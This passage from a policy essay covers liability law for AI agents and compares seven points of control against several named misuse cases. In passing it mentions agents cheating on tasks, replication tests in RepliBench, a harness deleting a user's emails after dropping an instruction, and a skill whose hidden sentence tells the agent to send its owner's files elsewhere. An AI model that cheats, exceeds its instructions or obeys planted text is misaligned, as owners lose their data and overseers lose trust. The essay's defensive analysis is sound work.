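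The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free harness into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the harness's defects.

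This is a sensible way to divide the risk between a volunteer and a company, but it leaves a gap when nobody sells the agent, as when a user downloads OpenClaw and connects it to a model. The user could claim against the model's developer, which charges for its service, but would have to show that the model was defective. That would be difficult if the harness had dropped an instruction, as Yue's did. OpenAI's support for OpenClaw's foundation could mean that the project is no longer non-commercial, although the directive's preamble suggests that software from a non-profit organisation is normally non-commercial.

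Many of the victims in earlier cases couldn't use the directive anyway. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover businesses, such as the shops that the Cairn hacker attacked, or damage to a person's reputation. These victims would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law, under which a framework author could still be liable for carelessness. In California, AB 316 applies to those who "developed, modified, or used" AI, but a court would have to decide whether someone who writes only the loop has developed the AI.

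### Seven places to intervene

Legal responsibility matters less if nobody can stop the agent. There are at least seven points at which someone could intervene, and these are rough judgements of whether each could have helped in four of the cases:

| Point of control | GTG-1002 | Cairn hacker | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partly | Partly | Probably | Probably |
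| Withholding weights | No | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Hosted access and identity checks | Yes | If the model was hosted | Partly | No |
| Harness defaults | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Skill marketplaces | No | No | No | No |
| Agent identifiers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Defence of targets | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |

**Training** has the widest effect because it shapes the model for everyone who uses it. Fable 5's low rate of cheating, with or without notes from earlier sessions, suggests that developers can do a lot through training. But a careful developer's training doesn't affect people who choose a less careful developer's model or retrain an open-weight one. Training also does little to limit hacking skills, which honest programmers need too.

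Withholding weights keeps all of a developer's safeguards in force, but each developer can decide only for its own models, and another usually publishes a similar model within months. The EU's AI Act puts some pressure on developers who publish weights. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, in which case their providers must assess and reduce the risks just as providers of closed models must. A developer outside the EU can avoid these obligations by clearly excluding the EU market. If a European company then builds the model into its product, that company becomes the model's provider, but criminals can still download the model and use it.

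**Hosted access** lets a provider apply controls to everyone who needs an account to use its model. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 this way. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. They also hindered the models in *RepliBench*, though attackers can get around these checks with stolen keys.

Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, whether closed or open, to monitor and report misuse. This is one of the more promising ideas for open-weight models, because most people who use the largest ones have to rent access from a host. The rule wouldn't cover people who run a smaller model such as GLM-5.3 on their own chips, or hosts in countries that don't adopt it.

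Framework authors control harness defaults, which protect people who leave the settings alone. A confirmation step in program code would probably have saved Yue's emails. But people can easily click past warnings and delete approval checks. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires OpenClaw's foundation to turn the sandbox on by default.

Controls on **skill marketplaces** are easy to apply but cover fewer attacks. A stricter rule on who could publish on ClawHub would probably have stopped much of January's malware campaign. But none of the four attacks in the table needed a marketplace, because the operators supplied their own tools. Malware scans may also miss a skill that contains no malicious code, only a sentence telling the agent to send its owner's files somewhere.

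Agent identifiers would let a website check which agent is visiting and who is responsible for it. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold such credentials. Police can see when a car has no number plate, but an agent without an identifier can look like a person using a browser. Identifiers would therefore help honest operators prove who they are, but would do little about dishonest ones unless websites turned away every visitor without a credential, including humans.

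They would be most useful where agents from different owners meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that a single organisation controls, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. From each of these settings to the next, the organisation that deploys an agent can do less by itself and depends more on shared rules and public infrastructure.

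**Defence of targets** works against every kind of attacker, whatever model or harness they use and whether or not they use AI. It doesn't prevent harms that don't involve a break-in, such as the post about Shambaugh, and some organisations can't afford it. But some defenders can protect many people. Firefox's developers can send an update to all their users, and an email company can scan all its customers' messages. Making such companies deliver fixes faster could get governments further than asking every shop to become an expert in security. It still wouldn't help a hospital whose equipment no longer gets updates.
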